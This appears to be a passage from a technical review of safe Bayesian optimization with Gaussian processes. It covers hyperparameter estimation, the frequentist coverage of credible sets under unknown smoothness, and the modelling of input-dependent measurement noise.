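Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, attribute this brittleness to a combination of weaknesses. The theory that justifies maximum likelihood assumes large data sets. The likelihood often has flat regions and several local peaks, so the result depends on where the search starts. A high likelihood also doesn't show that the kernel family is right, because the method only looks for the best hyperparameters within that family.

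Their remedies mainly improve the search. They express the hyperparameters on a logarithmic scale, keep them within smooth limits, and run the search from 16 starting points, keeping the best result. They ran 3,170 simulations on problems that included functions of 4 to 80 inputs. On one of these functions, a model from a standard library often learned only the average of the data, while their version of the same kind of model did not. Leave-one-out estimation, an alternative that scores each measurement by predicting it from the others, was usually overconfident when data were scarce.

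These remedies help when the likelihood has a good maximum that the software fails to find. With two equal readings, the maximum is in the wrong place, and a better search only finds that wrong maximum more reliably. Johnson and colleagues' limits don't prevent this, since they allow lengthscales from about 0.02 to 707. Their study also didn't involve safe sampling.

### Fixing the values in advance

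Many practitioners avoid estimating hyperparameters during a safe run. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that the hyperparameters influence which data the algorithm collects, and that estimating them from those data is known to give poor results in Bayesian optimization. They cite Bull's theorem and the loss of the confidence guarantee. They therefore fixed all hyperparameters before the first flight, choosing values to express what they already knew about the system.

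For the quadrotor's two controller gains, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and a lengthscale of 0.05, because they expected changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 to affect performance greatly. They searched a range 0.7 wide, or 14 lengthscales, for each gain, and deliberately included settings that were certain to crash the aircraft. In 30 flights with $\beta = 2$, the algorithm tested no setting below the safety threshold and found a much better controller. This is good evidence that cautious fixed values can work, but the people who chose them knew quadrotors well. They accept that the approach requires intuition about the process, and that building less knowledge into the prior means more experiments.

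Stenger and colleagues' objection that the right values for a truly unknown function may be unclear still applies. They list eight safe optimization studies with fixed hyperparameters, including the race-car study that reported safety violations. Fixing the values prevents the data from increasing the lengthscale during the run, but it does not correct a lengthscale that was too long from the start.

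It also doesn't guarantee that an optimizer will find the optimum. Yarotsky (2011), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, proved that expected improvement with a fixed squared-exponential kernel can fail on infinitely differentiable functions. In his numerical example, the tests converged to the starting point so quickly that the tenth was less than $10^{-43}$ away from it. If such a function had a better optimum outside the tested region, the optimizer would miss it. Yarotsky recommends rougher kernels such as the Matérn family.

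A compromise is to put a prior on the hyperparameters and maximize the likelihood multiplied by that prior. Stenger and colleagues recommend this for ordinary Bayesian optimization because it rules out absurd values without fixing the hyperparameters exactly. Early in a safe run, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. In the example with two equal readings, the likelihoods of an infinite lengthscale and a lengthscale of 1 differed by a factor of only 3.6, which even a moderately informative prior can outweigh. Choosing the prior therefore requires as much care as choosing a fixed value.

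Priors designed for ordinary optimization may be a poor choice for safe optimization. Stenger and colleagues report that priors favouring long lengthscales have given very good results on ordinary problems with many inputs. A lengthscale that is too long makes the search somewhat less efficient on those problems, but in a safe run it can cause an unsafe test.

### Learning the prior from related tasks

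Data from earlier tasks can supply some of the missing knowledge. An engineer may have data from other machines of the same type, or from a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Meta-learning a prior means using such data to choose the kernel and hyperparameters for the new task. The earlier data can cover the whole domain, including the unsafe part, so they can contain the steep drops that a safe run has to avoid.

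Stenger and colleagues describe related ways of reusing knowledge. One team used the predictions learned on one robot as the prior mean for a slightly different one. Another team built a kernel from simulations, which reduced the search from 50 parameters to 2.

The protection from earlier tasks grows with their number. Suppose an engineer knows the correct lengthscales for 19 earlier machines and uses the shortest of them for the new one. If the new machine is as likely as any of the others to have the shortest lengthscale of all 20, there is a 5% chance that its lengthscale is shorter than the model's. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 99 earlier machines.

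The calculation assumes that the new machine comes from the same population as the old ones, which may be false if it is worn or has a new motor. It also assumes that the earlier lengthscales are correct. If engineers estimated them from safe runs, they may all be too long for the same reason, and data from more machines would not remove the error.

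## When Bayesian credible sets contain the truth

The confidence theorems behind SafeOpt require a bound $B$ on the function's norm, and users rarely have one. A credible set is computed from the posterior and needs no such bound. It usually contains a fixed true function if the prior is rougher than the function, but if the prior is smoother, the coverage can fall to zero as data accumulate. Estimating the smoothness from the data works for many functions, but no method can ensure coverage for every function and still keep the set as narrow as possible.

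### Squared bias and posterior spread

Much of this theory uses the Gaussian sequence model, an idealized form of regression. It writes the function as a sum $f = \sum_i \theta_i e_i$ of basis functions that run from smooth to wiggly. The data are one noisy reading of each coefficient,

$$X_i = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} Z_i, \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots,$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The number $n$ measures how much information the data contain. For example, 1,000 evenly spread measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 correspond to $n = 1{,}000/0.1^2 = 100{,}000$.

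The prior gives $\theta_i$ a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means a smoother prior, and in one dimension it plays the same role as $\nu$ in a Matérn kernel. The posterior of each coefficient has

$$\text{mean } \frac{n}{n + i^{1+2\alpha}}\,X_i \quad\text{and variance}\quad \frac{1}{n + i^{1+2\alpha}}.$$

For small $i$, the posterior mean nearly equals the reading. Beyond about $i = n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$, the prior outweighs the data, and the posterior mean is close to zero whatever the true coefficient is. This shrinkage causes a systematic error called the bias.

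Suppose the true function has smoothness $s$, with $\theta_i^2 = i^{-1-2s}$. Summing over all coefficients gives, up to constants,

$$\text{squared bias} \approx n^{-2s/(1+2\alpha)}, \qquad \text{posterior spread} \approx n^{-2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)},$$

as long as $s < 1 + 2\alpha$. The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean, with a radius of the order of the square root of the spread. Distance here means the root-mean-square difference between two functions over the domain. With $n = 100{,}000$, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

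| Prior smoothness $\alpha$ | True smoothness $s$ | Bias | Credible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |

In the first row the prior is too smooth. It suppresses every coefficient beyond about the tenth, although these still contribute substantially to the function. With the constants included, the bias is 0.063 and the radius of the 95% ball is 0.013, so the ball almost never contains the function. More data make this worse, because the radius shrinks faster than the bias.

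In the third row, the prior is too rough. The ball contains the function, but it is about twice as wide as the ball from the correct prior.

### Coverage with a fixed prior

Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011) proved theorems about this comparison in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*. If $\alpha < s$, the coverage tends to 1 uniformly over functions of smoothness $s$ and bounded size. If $\alpha > s$, there is a function of smoothness $s$ whose coverage tends to 0. Not every such function fails, since some may be much smoother than $s$ requires. If $\alpha = s$, the coverage tends to 1 for each fixed function, but at every $n$ the ball still misses some functions.

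A 95% ball can cover the truth almost 100% of the time because its radius allows for too much bias. The posterior variance is the average squared error the model would make over functions drawn from its prior, and part of that error is bias. With $\alpha = 1$, bias accounts for a third of it. If the true function is smoother than the prior's draws, the bias almost disappears, but the radius still allows for it. The total error is then a sum of many small contributions that varies little between data sets, so it nearly always stays below the radius.

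Changing the signal variance can partly correct a wrong prior smoothness. Knapik and colleagues show that increasing the variance can make a smooth prior behave like one that is rougher by any amount. In the first row of the table, multiplying the signal standard deviation by $n^{1/3}$, or about 46, brings both the bias and the radius to the order of 0.02. A somewhat larger factor brings the coverage to 1. Reducing the variance, by contrast, can adapt a rough prior only to functions of smoothness up to $1 + 2\alpha$.

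These results concern a distance averaged over the domain, while SafeOpt checks one input at a time. For intervals around a single number computed from the function, such as its value at one input, Knapik and colleagues find a stricter cut-off of $\alpha = s - 1/2$. It is stricter because $s$ measures smoothness averaged over the domain, and a function can be rougher than that near a particular input. Someone who knows only the average smoothness therefore has to choose a prior that is another half degree rougher.

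*Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2017) derives the exact limiting coverage of credible intervals in GP regression. It assumes that the inputs are random, the noise level is known, and the user fixes the kernel and changes its signal variance with $n$ in a prescribed way. If the prior is rougher than the function, a 95% interval at one input covers the true value 97.6% of the time with a Matérn kernel of $\nu = 3/2$, and about 97% of the time with $\nu = 5/2$. For $\nu = 3/2$, the posterior variance is 4/3 of the prediction's actual variance, and widening a 95% interval by a factor of $\sqrt{4/3}$ raises its coverage to 97.6%. Bands that must hold at every input simultaneously also cover more often than their nominal level. If the prior is too smooth, the coverage of both intervals and bands tends to zero for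 some functions.

In their simulations, the failure occurred with only 200 measurements per data set. The true function was jagged, with smoothness just under 0.7 on a scale where a Matérn kernel has smoothness $\nu + 1/2$, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. A simultaneous 90% band contained the whole function in 99.3% of 1,000 data sets with $\nu = 0.1$, and in none of them with $\nu = 1.2$. The common choice of $\nu = 3/2$ is smoother still, so a user with a similarly jagged function could expect the same failure.

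### When the data choose the smoothness

In *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) give two drawbacks of deliberately choosing a rough prior. The function estimate becomes less accurate, and the user can't tell how rough the prior needs to be because the true smoothness is unknown. They therefore studied empirical Bayes in the sequence model, choosing $\alpha$ to maximize the marginal likelihood.

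This method estimates the true function very well. Even when $s$ is unknown, the posterior mean approaches the true function at nearly the best rate possible for that $s$, and the credible radius shrinks at a matching rate. But Szabó and colleagues prove that the credible set fails to contain some true functions, and they construct an example.

Its coefficients follow the pattern $\theta_i^2 = i^{-1-2s}$, except in long gaps where they are all zero. The gaps might run from 10 to 100, then from 1,000 to 100,000, with the ratio of end to start growing each time. At any noise level, the data can resolve coefficients only up to a certain point. When that point lies near the end of a gap, the resolvable coefficients in the gap are all zero, so the function looks much smoother than it is. The marginal likelihood then selects too large an $\alpha$, which makes the ball too small to include the nonzero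 coefficients after the gap. This recurs at each gap as $n$ grows, so the coverage never settles at a high value.

The polished tail condition rules out such functions. It says that, however far along the sequence one starts, the next block of coefficients must contain at least a fixed fraction of all the energy (the sum of squared coefficients) that is left. In symbols, for some constants $L_0$ and $N_0$,

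$$\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \theta_i^2 \;\le\; L_0 \sum_{i=N}^{2N} \theta_i^2 \qquad \text{for all } N \ge N_0.$$

A function with $\theta_i^2 = i^{-3}$ satisfies the condition, since the next block always holds about three quarters of the remaining energy. The function with gaps violates it, because at the start of each long gap the next block is empty although energy remains further on. The condition justifies extrapolation because it ensures that the part of the function the data can resolve limits the size of the part hidden by noise.

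Szabó and colleagues prove that, for all functions that satisfy the condition with given constants, the coverage tends to 1 if the user multiplies the credible radius by a large enough constant $L$. The explicit value of $L$ in their theorem is too large to use. It is $24^2 = 576$ if blocks run from $N$ to $2N$ and the largest $\alpha$ allowed is 2. A much smaller factor may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't give one.

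They give several reasons to regard the excluded functions as rare. A function drawn from any of the priors satisfies the condition with probability one, and removing the exceptions makes estimation hardly any easier. But they also point out that anyone can turn any function into an uncovered one by changing only its tail, the coefficients too small for the data to show. No data set can therefore confirm the condition. The argument from the prior also has little force for a user who doubts the prior. An engineer may doubt it because, for example, a gearbox adds a faint, fine ripple to a smooth response.

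Sniekers and van der Vaart (2015), in *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior*, proved similar results for regression at fixed inputs. They estimated the signal variance and kept the rest of the kernel fixed. Under a version of the polished tail condition, the inflated credible sets contain the true function with probability tending to 1, and their size adapts to the function's smoothness.

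The credible sets describe the function's values only at inputs where it has already been measured, but SafeOpt also needs a band at inputs it hasn't measured yet. For intervals at individual inputs, the theorem guarantees only that they contain the true value at any chosen fraction of the measured inputs, such as 99%. The other 1% could include the inputs where the model dangerously overestimates safety.

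*Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (Rousseau and Szabo, 2016) extends the condition to density estimation, classification and other models. Its priors use a finite number of basis functions and let the data determine how many. The condition now requires that multiplying this number by some constant always reduces the approximation error by at least a fixed factor. A function with ever longer gaps fails this version too, because adding basis functions inside a gap doesn't reduce the error.

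### The squared-exponential kernel does worse

Empirical Bayes fails only for unusual functions under the priors that Szabó and colleagues used, but it fails for typical functions under a close relative of the squared-exponential prior that Hadji and Szabó studied. Their prior variances are $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$, which fall exponentially in $i$, and a larger $a$ corresponds to a shorter lengthscale. They choose $a$ using the marginal likelihood.

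Self-similar functions have squared coefficients that all lie between two fixed multiples of $i^{-1-2s}$. They are the best-behaved functions of finite smoothness and satisfy the polished tail condition, but the coverage tends to zero for every one of them. Multiplying the radius by a constant, or by any factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, doesn't prevent this. The estimated lengthscale is too long because a prior with exponentially falling variances can't match coefficients that fall like a power of $i$.

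The same method works for functions that suit the prior. If a function's coefficients fall exponentially and fast enough, as they do for certain analytic functions, a constant inflation factor brings the coverage to 1. But this class is far smaller and excludes functions with a kink.

Hadji and Szabó offer two corrections. The first multiplies the credible set's radius by a constant times $\log n$, which gives coverage tending to 1 under the polished tail condition. The second multiplies the estimate of $a$ by $\log n$, which shortens the lengthscale by that factor. This correction works for self-similar functions when combined with a constant inflation factor. They prefer the second because it gives narrower sets.

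They also tested both corrections, without the constant factors, in ordinary regression with the actual squared-exponential kernel. The inputs were random, the noise variance was 0.5, and standard software estimated the hyperparameters. The table shows how often, in 100 repetitions, 95% intervals contained the true value at two inputs, one of them at the function's highest peak.

| Method | Measurements | Coverage at $x = 0.25$ | Coverage at the peak | Average width |
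|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 84% | 1% | 0.40 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1,000 | 57% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Interval times $\log n$ | 100 | 100% | 96% | 1.82 |
| Interval times $\log n$ | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Shorter lengthscale | 100 | 98% | 35% | 0.75 |
| Shorter lengthscale | 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 0.43 |

At a third input, $x = 0.75$, even the uncorrected intervals covered the true value at least 92% of the time, so a test that averaged over the domain could have missed most of the problem. The preferred correction raises coverage at the peak to only about half, because its theorem concerns average error and a sharp peak contributes little to the average. Flipping the function upside down turns the peak into a trough without changing the coverage, since the model is symmetric about zero. A smooth model tends to flatten troughs, so its band would lie above the true value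 there, where a valid lower bound matters most for safe optimization. Only the $\log n$ inflation gave adequate coverage at the peak, and it made the intervals 4.6 to 6.9 times wider.

### Why no band can adapt and stay honest

A better estimator of the smoothness would not remove the underlying problem. Rousseau and Szabo describe two desirable properties of a confidence set. An honest set contains the true function with at least the stated probability once $n$ is large enough, and the same $n$ suffices for every function considered possible. An adaptive set is as small as the function's actual smoothness allows. In general, no set can have both properties, Bayesian or otherwise.

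For example, suppose an engineer takes 200 evenly spaced measurements of a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and a straight line fits the data well. If the function is a line, a band of about 0.03 on each side is enough to contain it. But suppose the function might also have a dip 0.1 deep and 0.01 wide at some unknown place. Only two measurements would fall in the dip, and it would lower their average by 0.1, which is 1.4 times the standard deviation of that average. Noise alone lowers the average at least that much in about eight of the 100 possible places.

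The data therefore can't show whether there is a dip. A band that is valid with or without the dip must reach about 0.1 below the line nearly everywhere, even if the function is perfectly straight. More measurements would reveal this dip, but not a narrower or shallower one.

According to *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016), Low proved in 1997 that when estimating a probability density at one point, an honest interval whose length depends on the data can't be shorter on average than a fixed-length interval designed for the roughest densities under consideration. Sniekers and van der Vaart describe the same limit for regression, where the worst functions in the class determine the size of an honest set even if the true function is much smoother.

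*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) traces the problem to "deceptive" functions, which appear smoother than they are. Some adaptive bands eventually become valid for every function, but the amount of data needed depends on the unknown function. A user therefore never knows whether the band is valid yet, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether a test is safe.

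Researchers have restored honest adaptation by excluding deceptive functions, usually through self-similarity or the polished tail condition. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) proves that honest adaptive bands exist for a class that leaves out functions too close to a smoother class, provided the user knows a bound on the functions' size. So users still need a bound like $B$ even without the RKHS framework.

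### Unknown smoothness in optimization

A milder form of the same limit applies to optimizers. Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove that for functions of one input, no algorithm can achieve the best possible rate of cumulative regret for two different Matérn smoothness levels at once. Cumulative regret is the total reward an algorithm loses over $T$ rounds by not testing the best input every time.

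The best regret rate is $T^{0.583}$ for $\nu = 5/2$ and $T^{0.625}$ for $\nu = 3/2$. An algorithm that achieves the $\nu = 5/2$ rate without knowing $\nu$ must have regret of at least order $T^{0.65}$ on some function with $\nu = 3/2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is worse than the best rate for $\nu = 3/2$ by a factor of $T^{0.025}$, or about 1.3 after 10,000 rounds. The regret is higher because an algorithm with low regret on smooth functions explores too little to find a narrow bump on a rough one.

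A method that runs several optimizers with different values of $\nu$ and gradually favours the better ones can match this lower bound for some pairs of smoothness levels. Liu and Singh also note that an algorithm judged only by its final answer can adapt without loss in rate. Not knowing the smoothness therefore makes it only modestly harder to find a good input. For a safe optimizer, however, the undetected bump may be a dip below the threshold, and the damage from testing it doesn't average out over later rounds.

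### How far the theorems apply to safe exploration

Most of the positive results describe the limit as $n$ grows, but a safe run may have only 20 or 30 measurements. They also assume that the measurements eventually cover the whole domain. SafeOpt has to assess the safety of inputs just outside its measurements, where there is little data to inform the posterior mean or make the polished tail condition useful.

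Average error is also a poor measure of safety. A ball of radius 0.013 around the posterior mean, like the one in the first example, contains functions that fall 0.4 below the mean over an interval of length 0.001, so even perfect coverage by such a ball wouldn't establish that a particular input is safe. Yang and colleagues' simultaneous bands do account for the error at the worst point, but only for a fixed prior that is rougher than the truth.

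A further obstacle is that the coverage theorems don't allow the algorithm to choose its inputs as it goes. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem does, but it requires a norm bound that the coverage theorems don't need.

The negative results transfer more easily to safe algorithms. If a credible set misses the function even with plentiful, well-spread data and a known noise level, there is little reason to trust it under worse conditions. Given the impossibility result, there is also no reason to expect that choosing inputs more cleverly would help in general, since a safe algorithm has fewer inputs to choose from than one that may measure anywhere.

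Papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the coverage theory but do not remove these restrictions. *Hyperparameter Selection via Early Stopping for Bayesian Semilinear PDEs* (2025) proves that coverage tends to 1 when the hyperparameter is chosen from the data, but only for functions whose coefficients follow an exact power law. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives intervals for integrals, and their coverage is eventually at least the nominal level when the inputs are evenly spread or random. An integral is an average over the domain, so it is an easier target than the function's lowest point. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) reports that, in experiments with Matérn models, selecting parameters on the data used for prediction lowers coverage, especially with few measurements.

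For a safe run, the user therefore has to choose how rough a function to guard against. This requires only a lower limit on the smoothness, and a prior rougher than that limit gives a conservative set. The set is often only moderately wider. In the sequence model, guarding against $s = 1$ when the truth is $s = 2$ widens it by a factor of about $n^{1/15}$, which is 2.2 for $n = 100{,}000$ and 1.7 for 20 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 ($n = 2{,}000$). But the lower limit has to come from knowledge of the machine, because a deceptive function would produce the same data as a smooth one.

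## Measurement noise that varies with the input

The coverage theorems and most of the examples so far assume measurement noise of the same size everywhere. On many machines the noise is heteroscedastic, meaning its size depends on the input. A model with a single noise level then gives some measurements too much weight and others too little, and either mistake can lead it to certify an unsafe input. With varying noise, the engineer must also decide what "safe" means, because a setting with a safe average can still produce dangerous individual results.

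In controller tuning, measurement noise can vary with the setting being tuned. Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, tuned a controller that simulates many randomly perturbed action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those that perform better. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly the average favours the best sequences. When the controller had to swing up a two-link pendulum, the total reward varied much more from run to run at high temperatures than at low ones.

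### Safe on average or safe every time

Some noise comes from the sensor, when the machine behaves the same way each time and only the reading is off. Other noise is real variation in the machine's behavior, as when gusts of wind push a quadrotor closer to an obstacle on some flights. SafeOpt's theorem concerns $f(x)$, the mean outcome at $x$. The mean is usually what matters for sensor noise, but with real variation the engineer may need every outcome to be acceptable.

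Suppose the threshold is 0, the mean outcome is 1 and the noise is Gaussian. With a noise variance of 0.05, an outcome falls below the threshold about four times in a million. With a variance of 0.5, it does so 7.9% of the time. SafeOpt would be right to certify both settings, since both means are safe. Repeated tests make the engineer surer of the mean but leave these failure rates unchanged. To keep the rate at 1% or less, the mean must satisfy

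$$f(x) \ge h + 2.33\,\rho(x),$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the standard deviation of the noise at $x$. This requires a mean of 0.52 in the quieter case and 1.64 in the noisier one.

Judging individual outcomes also requires more information than judging the mean. Estimating the mean at an untested input requires the noise level only at the inputs already measured, because it determines how much weight each reading should get. Judging individual outcomes requires the noise level at the untested input as well, before the first test there.

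### One noise level for a quiet half and a noisy half

In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) tested a safe exploration algorithm on a domain with a noise variance of 0.05 in one half and 0.5 in the other. They gave the algorithm both values. An engineer who has worked only in the low-noise half might instead assume a variance of 0.05 everywhere.

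If this engineer takes ten repeated readings at an input in the noisy half, their average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5/10} = 0.224$, but the model computes $\sqrt{0.05/10} = 0.071$. If we ignore the prior, a nominal 95% interval of two computed standard deviations on each side extends 0.141 from the average, which is 0.63 of the actual standard deviation. The interval contains the true value 47% of the time, and its lower end is above the true value 26% of the time instead of 2.3%. More repeats narrow the interval but leave its coverage at 47%, because the actual and computed standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

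Estimating one variance from both halves is less harmful but harder to notice. With equal amounts of data from each half, the pooled variance is 0.275, and the interval covers the true value 86% of the time in the noisy half and almost always in the quiet half. Average coverage is 93%, so a check over the whole domain would show little wrong. Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues (2019) use soil phosphorus measurements in *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation* to illustrate how a constant-noise GP can underestimate the noise in part of the domain.

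### Structure that looks like noise

The pooled variance is too large in the quiet half, which widens the band there but can still make the lower bound too high. Suppose the model has a variance of $s^2 = 0.05$ at some quiet input, where the function dips 0.6 below the prediction. The engineer takes one reading, which equals the true value. The model moves its prediction towards the reading by the fraction $s^2/(s^2 + \sigma_n^2)$. With the correct noise variance of 0.05, it moves halfway, and with $\beta = 2$ the new lower bound is 0.62 below the old prediction, just low enough to include the dip. With the pooled variance, it moves only 15% of the way, and the lower bound is 0.50 below the old prediction. The band is wider but misses the true value because the model treats most of the dip as noise.

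A wrong noise level distorts the estimated lengthscale, and vice versa. In the noisy half, readings at two inputs with nearly equal function values typically differ by about 1. Under a model with a noise variance of 0.05 and a signal variance of 1, differences that large are typical only if the correlation between the two function values is about 0.55. For a squared-exponential kernel, this means a lengthscale of about 0.9 times the distance between the inputs. The model therefore fits the noise as rapid variation in the function, and exploration may stall.

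In the quiet half, the error is the opposite. A sine wave with an amplitude of 0.67 adds 0.225 to the variance of the readings, for a total of 0.275 including the real noise. If the readings are sparse, a model with the pooled variance and a very long lengthscale can fit a flat function and attribute all the scatter to noise. The troughs are then 0.67 lower than the model predicts.

Repeated readings at the same input can separate the two explanations. The function's value doesn't change between repeats, so any scatter among them is noise.

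### An upper limit on the noise

The standard formula for $\beta$ allows the noise to vary with the input, as long as $R$ is large enough for the noise at every input the algorithm may test. In the example, $R = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ keeps the guarantee valid in both halves. Teutsch and colleagues note that their own bounds also remain valid, but become wider, when the user replaces the exact noise parameters with upper limits.

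This makes the band wider than necessary in the quiet half. For example, suppose that $B = 2$ is the norm bound, $\delta = 0.01$, the signal variance is 1 and there are ten readings at one quiet input. With $R^2$ and the GP's noise variance both set to 0.5, the band extends 1.20 on each side of the prediction. If the user knew that the noise variance there was 0.05 and set both to that value, the band would extend only 0.41.

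Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, show how wasteful a single noise limit can be. They take an ordinary optimization problem and add a noisier copy of every input, with the same function value. An optimizer could ignore the copies, but a performance guarantee based on one noise limit gets worse without bound as the copies become noisier, and standard optimizers do not favor the less noisy version.

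The band can be useless if it relies only on a weak property of the noise, such as its variance. Teutsch and colleagues simulated a control problem with skewed noise that had heavier tails than a Gaussian's. The controller could find a certifiably safe action for 71.6% of the test states after 1,000 measurements when it used a bound designed for such tails, but it never found one when the bound used only the noise variance.

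Using a single noise limit $R$ assumes that no untested setting is noisier than $R$. For sensor noise, a manufacturer's specification may justify this assumption. For wind or a controller's own randomness, the engineer needs some other justification, and readings from the quiet half can't provide it.

### Weighting each measurement by its noise

If the noise at each tested input is known, the model can give quiet measurements more weight. Kirschner and Krause replace $\sigma_n^2 I$ in the posterior formulas with a diagonal matrix of the noise variances at the tested inputs:

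$$\Sigma_t = \mathrm{diag}\left(\rho^2(x_1), \dots, \rho^2(x_t)\right).$$

They prove that the band is valid at all inputs and in all rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \Sigma_t^{-1} K_t\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The proof divides each measurement by its noise level. After this rescaling, all measurements are equally noisy, so the older theorem for constant noise applies. The result therefore also covers inputs that the algorithm chooses in response to earlier measurements. In the example with ten readings, this formula gives the narrow band of 0.41 in the quiet half and still 1.20 in the noisy half.

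The noise levels can also guide the choice of the next measurement. Kirschner and Krause tested this on a linear function with 30 candidate inputs, whose noise standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 1. Among the methods with a performance guarantee, the one that lost the least reward used the noise levels both to weight its measurements and to choose them. They did not measure safety.

Bottero and colleagues applied the idea to safe exploration. Their algorithm tests the safe input whose measurement should reveal the most about whether some other input is safe, so it accounts for how noisy that measurement will be. On functions of nine and ten variables with the two noise levels, it found better safe inputs than methods that choose the input with the widest band. A noisy input keeps a wide band even after several measurements, so those methods tended to stay near the starting point. The experiment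 supports the selection rule but doesn't test what happens when the noise levels are wrong.

Teutsch and colleagues' noise allowance, which depends on the measurements' weights in the prediction, also accommodates unequal noise. If $h_i(x)$ is the weight of the $i$-th measurement at $x$ and the errors are independent, the allowance is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \rho^2(x_i)\,h_i(x)^2}.$$

A noisy measurement then widens the band only where the prediction depends on it. However, the proof assumes the inputs are fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly cover SafeOpt.

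All of these formulas can bound the mean at an untested input without using the noise level there. But the user must supply $\rho(x)$ as soon as the algorithm tests $x$, and a single reading gives almost no information about it. Kirschner and Krause assume that $\rho$ is known and suggest estimating it from data as future work.

### Learning the noise with a second Gaussian process

Goldberg and colleagues proposed in 1998 to model the noise with a GP of its own. The first GP describes the function, and the second describes the logarithm of the noise variance, which ensures that the variance is always positive:

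$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, r(x_i)\right), \qquad \log r \sim \mathrm{GP}.$$

The combined model is no longer a GP, and Guzman and colleagues note that exact inference is impossible without slow random simulation. Kersting and colleagues published a faster approximation in 2007, which Griffiths and colleagues use:

1. Fit an ordinary GP with constant noise.
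2. Estimate the noise at each measured input from the difference between the reading and the fitted model, and take the logarithm.
3. Fit a second GP to these logarithms.
4. Refit the first GP, with the second one supplying the noise variances.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the results stop changing.

The final model treats the most likely noise level at each input as if it were known, which is risky with few measurements. Even if the function were known exactly, the logarithm of one squared Gaussian error would have a standard deviation of 2.2, so a single reading determines the noise variance only to within a factor of about nine. That is nearly as large as the difference between the quiet and the noisy half. To estimate the noise more precisely, the second GP has to average over neighbouring inputs, and the number of inputs depends on its lengthscale.

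In untested regions, the second GP reverts to its prior. Suppose all measurements come from the quiet half and the software sets the prior mean to the average log variance observed there. The model then predicts a variance of about 0.05 in the noisy half too. The true log variance there is 2.3 higher, so a margin of two standard deviations includes it only if the second GP's prior standard deviation is at least 1.15. An engineer who chooses this standard deviation is in effect deciding in advance how much noisier the untested region might be.

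Griffiths and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting with 25 to 129 measurements at random points from across the domain or data set. A safe run can't do that. Guzman and colleagues use a simpler noise model with a fixed form,

$$\rho(x) = z\exp\left(b^\top \phi(x)\right) + \zeta,$$

where $\phi(x)$ contains features such as powers of the input, and the user fits $b$ to data. It needs less computation, but extrapolation then depends on the chosen features. With polynomial features, a slight trend in the quiet half can turn into a huge or a vanishing noise level further away.

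### Repeated measurements and risk-averse optimization

Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, measure each chosen input $k$ times and compute the mean and the variance of the readings. Their algorithm, RAHBO, looks for the input that maximizes

$$f(x) - \alpha\rho^2(x),$$

where the user sets $\alpha$ to express how much noise matters. It models the noise variance with a second GP, this time without a logarithm, and computes a confidence band for it. The upper end of that band then serves as the noise variance in the GP for $f$. If the noise band is valid, so is the band for $f$, which makes this step useful for safe optimization as well.

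Ten Gaussian readings give a fairly rough estimate of the noise variance. A 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 3.3 times the estimate, which is usually enough to tell 0.05 from 0.5. Taking ten readings at every input requires many experiments, though. With ten flights per controller setting, Berkenkamp and colleagues' 30 quadrotor flights would have covered only three settings. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) reduces the number of repeats by using the estimated uncertainty to choose how many to take at each input.

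On a test function with three equally high peaks, a standard optimizer most often chose the noisiest peak, while RAHBO tended to choose the least noisy one. In a simulation based on real measurements of the Swiss X-ray laser SwissFEL, RAHBO tuned four parameters and found settings with much lower noise and only slightly lower average performance.

RAHBO has no safety constraint. When it chooses an input to test, it uses the lower end of the noise band, so it treats an unexplored region as quiet until measurements prove otherwise. A safe algorithm would have to use the upper end. For Gaussian noise, it could require before each test that

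$$\underline{f}_t(x) - 2.33\,\sqrt{\overline{\rho^2_t}(x)} \ge h,$$

where $\overline{\rho^2_t}(x)$ is the upper end of the noise band. If both bands hold, each test then has at most a 1% chance of a bad outcome.

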